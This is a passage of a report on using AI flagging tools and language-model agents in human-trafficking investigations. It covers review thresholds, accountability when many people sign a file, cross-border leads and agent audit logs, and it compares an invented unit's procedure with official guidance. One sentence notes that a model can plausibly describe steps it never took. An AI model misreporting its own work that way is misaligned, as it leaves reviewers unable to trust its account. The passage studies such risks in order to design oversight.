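Whether those 235 extra mistakes are acceptable depends on what "forward" means. They may well be acceptable if a support worker sends each person a discreet message and victims are reached months earlier, but not if police stop people's cars or search their homes. So the unit could use quick reviews to decide on offers of help and save full reviews for steps that a person can't refuse.

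Emergencies need a separate rule. If an advertisement appears to show a child, or a woman has texted someone that she can't leave, officers should act on what they know and complete the full review within a day. They must complete it even if they find a victim, because other people may still be in the cluster by mistake. A supervisor should count how often officers use this exception, because the wish to avoid paperwork can make ordinary cases seem urgent.

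Someone should also be responsible for delays in reviewing flags. A wrongful arrest leaves a record with a date and a signature, but no one has to sign anything when a flag goes unread for eight months. Recording when each flag arrived, and who decided to leave it, would make the harm from delay easier to compare with the harm from wrongful arrest.

### Who the human is when nobody sees the whole file

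The procedure in the table depends on people understanding what they sign, and German research suggests that they may not. Brandner and Louban drew partly on PEGASUS, a project on analysing mixed data in organised crime cases, for which researchers interviewed investigators and data analysts. They write of "humans in the loops", in the plural, because a single case passes through so many people and programs.

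In principle, an investigator in such a case asks a prosecutor for permission to monitor and seize a phone. Forensic analysts examine it, and the investigator takes their findings back to the prosecutor to seek further measures or an arrest warrant. In practice, investigators depend on lengthy exchanges with separate specialists for texts and images, and on outside translators for messages in languages or slang they can't understand. Brandner and Louban report that individual and organisational responsibility often appears unclear, and that police need to handle errors better.

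Adding reviewers doesn't always add checking. If four people each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the bad name match in the Reyes file, all four would miss it about 6% of the time. But if the detective, the prosecutor and a foreign partner all assume that the analyst has checked it, the error would get through 50% of the time, even though all four have put their names on the file.

One remedy is for each person to sign a specific statement that they can verify. The analyst signs that the saved pages support each link. The detective lists the innocent explanations that were investigated and signs that none of them fits. The prosecutor signs that the corroboration doesn't trace back to the same software output.

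A single case owner, senior enough to stop the operation, then signs for the decision itself. This person must have access to the entire file and refuse to proceed if a statement is missing. Brandner and Louban propose posts that combine technical and investigative expertise, which would suit this role. They also suggest ombudspersons to whom staff could report harmful uses of AI. An analyst could turn to them if the case owner ignored an objection.

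This arrangement is harder to maintain across borders. In *Operation CyberProtect III*, officers from seven European countries spent 19 to 22 May 2026 looking for trafficking on subscription sites, where customers pay for content that is often sexually explicit. INTERPOL's *Police ‘hackathon’ identifies sexual exploitation networks on content subscription sites* (2026) explains that criminal networks lure people with promises of income, then exploit them. INTERPOL organised the exercise with the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It produced dozens of leads, including suspect profiles and potential victims.

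Working jointly helps because the person in the videos may live in one country and whoever controls the account in another, and officers in the same room can settle in minutes what would take weeks by formal request. Four days of searching produced "dozens of leads", but only later inquiries can show how many were right. For example, an agency that manages accounts for 30 willing performers would appear at the centre of a network chart, just as a trafficker would.

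After an operation ends, a name that an officer noted as a possibility can reach another country as "identified in an INTERPOL operation", much as Kimberlee Williams became someone whom police had "recognized". Any lead sent to a partner should therefore include the name, the saved page, an explanation of how a person or program made each link, any links that analysts have rejected, and contact details for someone who can answer questions.

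The receiving force should then treat the name as a lead and repeat the source check itself, because its officers will be the ones acting on it. The sending force needs a list of everyone who received the lead so that it can recall the lead if it later finds that a link was false. Without the list, the error may remain in the records of seven countries.

### When AI agents assemble the file

A language-model agent chooses its own next steps, such as which database to search, instead of just answering one question. An agent could do most of the work behind the Reyes lead by gathering the records, proposing the links and writing the one-page summary.

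As of 2026, police are publicly known to use language models for the narrower tasks of translating seized messages, ranking chat-room users and drafting reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* (2026) warns that inaccurate, incomplete or biased AI-written reports could undermine the criminal justice system. No force appears to have announced that it lets AI agents map a trafficking network from the first search to the final summary, but police don't publish everything they use, so this is weak evidence that none does.

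The closest documented example comes from outside policing. In October 2025 Polaris, the organisation that runs the US trafficking hotline, described a prototype built with two technology companies. One AI agent analyses the data, another checks its output against trusted sources, and a human remains in the loop. The prototype estimates trafficking risk for whole counties, and child poverty was the strongest predictor. Polaris still had to validate the findings. A mistake could send prevention money to the wrong county, but it wouldn't put an individual's car on a watchlist.

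A validating agent would be useful in police work too, because it could catch a sentence that no record supports, but it would be much less likely to catch an error in the records themselves. If the database has wrongly merged Dana Reyes's record with the hotel guest's, the agent that checks the sentence "Reyes paid for four rooms" will find the same entry as the agent that wrote it and approve the sentence.

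For a person to review an agent's work, the file should show:

- every search, including those that found nothing
- the exact passage behind each sentence in the summary
- whether the agent read a link on a page or inferred it
- the links and explanations it considered and dropped
- the instructions it received and the version of the model

The software that runs the agent should produce this log automatically. The agent's own account of what it did isn't a substitute, because a language model can write a plausible description of steps it never took.

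Searches that found nothing deserve particular attention. Suppose an agent looks for Dana Reyes in eight hotel registers and finds a "D. Reyes" in one. A reviewer who reads a summary mentioning only that match could mistake it for part of a pattern, when the seven registers without a match suggest a coincidence.

Agents also need limits on what they can do without permission. An agent should stop for approval before it opens another type of database, for the same reason that the German constitutional court favoured limits on automatic matching steps. It should not be able to add a name to a watchlist or send a lead to another force, so that a person can reject its work before anyone outside the unit sees it.

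Accurate agents will still make mistakes at this scale. If each sentence in a 40-sentence summary has a 99% chance of being faithful to the records, and errors are independent, about a third of the 780 summaries (about 260) will contain at least one error. A reviewer with limited time should start with the sentences that would justify the next step, such as "books accommodation for the women", and leave the description of the website until last.

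If an agent laid out every source beside the claim it supports, a full review might take 30 minutes instead of two hours, and all 780 reviews would take 390 hours. That is still more than twice the time the unit has, but adding a second analyst would provide nearly enough.

An agent could also read all 12,000 clusters in depth and perhaps find some of the 48 missed cases, but it would probably send more leads to the same few detectives. The Council of the Baltic Sea States, announcing its protocol on what investigators should do after identifying a possible trafficking case, argued that prosecutions are low because turning identification into solid court cases is still a challenge. Investigators told DIG's developers much the same, so agents may help more by finding corroboration than by adding flags.

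### How the procedure compares with official guidance

The College of Policing's *Scoping, risk and commissioning* (2025) tells British police forces to include the human in the loop when they calculate the cost of an AI tool, and to consider whether they have the capacity to act on faster and more numerous risk assessments. The invented unit should therefore have put the 1,560 hours in its business case. If it couldn't pay for them, it could have raised the threshold for a flag and accepted that it would miss more victims, or decided not to buy the tool.

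The College of Policing also advises forces to decide at the outset how they will measure success, and to set a baseline. It warns that a predictive tool can become less accurate as the data or the relationships behind it change. Traffickers move to new websites and adopt new wording, so a catch rate of 80% measured last year may no longer hold. The unit would need to repeat its test on known cases, perhaps every six months.

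The rules on signatures should include the College's advice that, before using AI to produce documents such as witness statements, a force should ask prosecutors and social services whether they are content to receive them. A prosecutor who hasn't agreed to this may not know to look for the software's role in a file, and may mistake a generated summary for a detective's own account.

The College also points forces to the risk assessment in the AI toolkit that INTERPOL developed with UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute. The assessment scores each risk by its likelihood and the harm it would cause. This resembles matching review to consequence, but a force should be careful about combining the two scores. If it multiplies likelihood by harm, each on a scale of 1 to 5, an almost certain nuisance (5 × 1) scores the same as a rare wrongful imprisonment (1 × 5). More sampling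 might be enough for the nuisance, but the risk of wrongful imprisonment calls for stronger evidence before each arrest.

In September 2026, GRETA and the CBSS task force on trafficking published a policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trafficking*. According to the Council of Europe's announcement, *AI and human trafficking* (2026), the brief warns against relying too heavily on AI's conclusions and sets out six principles: human oversight, accountability, transparent systems whose results people can explain, fair treatment without discrimination, respect for privacy and security, and responsible conduct by the professionals who use AI.

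The invented unit's procedure is one way to put most of these principles into practice. It supports accountability by giving the case an owner, and transparency by recording a source for every link. It does less for fairness, because a tendency to flag mostly migrants would show only across many files. To detect it, someone needs to compare flags, rejections and eventual findings across groups, including flags that nobody reviewed.

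PILA's *GRETA Welcomes UK Anti-Trafficking Measures but Calls for Further Reform* (2026) reports that GRETA praised the UK's use of web-crawling technology and digital tools to detect trafficking and gather evidence. GRETA also called for more resources, better coordination between agencies and stronger financial investigations, all of which would shorten the unit's queue.

The brief drew on the 2025 conference in Malta, where another workshop discussed what had gone wrong with existing tools. The Council of Europe's *Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Combating Trafficking in Human Beings* (2025) describes a tool that searched sex advertisements for signs of children. It often flagged adults who sold sex by choice, particularly migrants and people from racial minorities. Websites banned some of them and others attracted police attention, but they were not notified and could not appeal.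 About 20 people took part in the 90-minute workshop, so its report can't show how common such harms are, but it does identify problems to plan for.

The workshop's participants wanted survivors, frontline workers and over-policed communities to help design these systems, instead of being consulted after the systems are built. That would improve the review, because an analyst can test only the innocent explanations they think of. A woman who has sold sex independently might have suggested at once that Mia had borrowed the phone.

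The invented procedure also lacks an appeal, which is a weakness. Dana Reyes can't correct a file she doesn't know exists, and police can't warn a suspected trafficker during a covert investigation. But once it is safe, they could tell people about a mistaken stop or search and explain how to have the record corrected. For people who never find out, an independent inspector could check a random sample of closed files to make sure the false links are gone.
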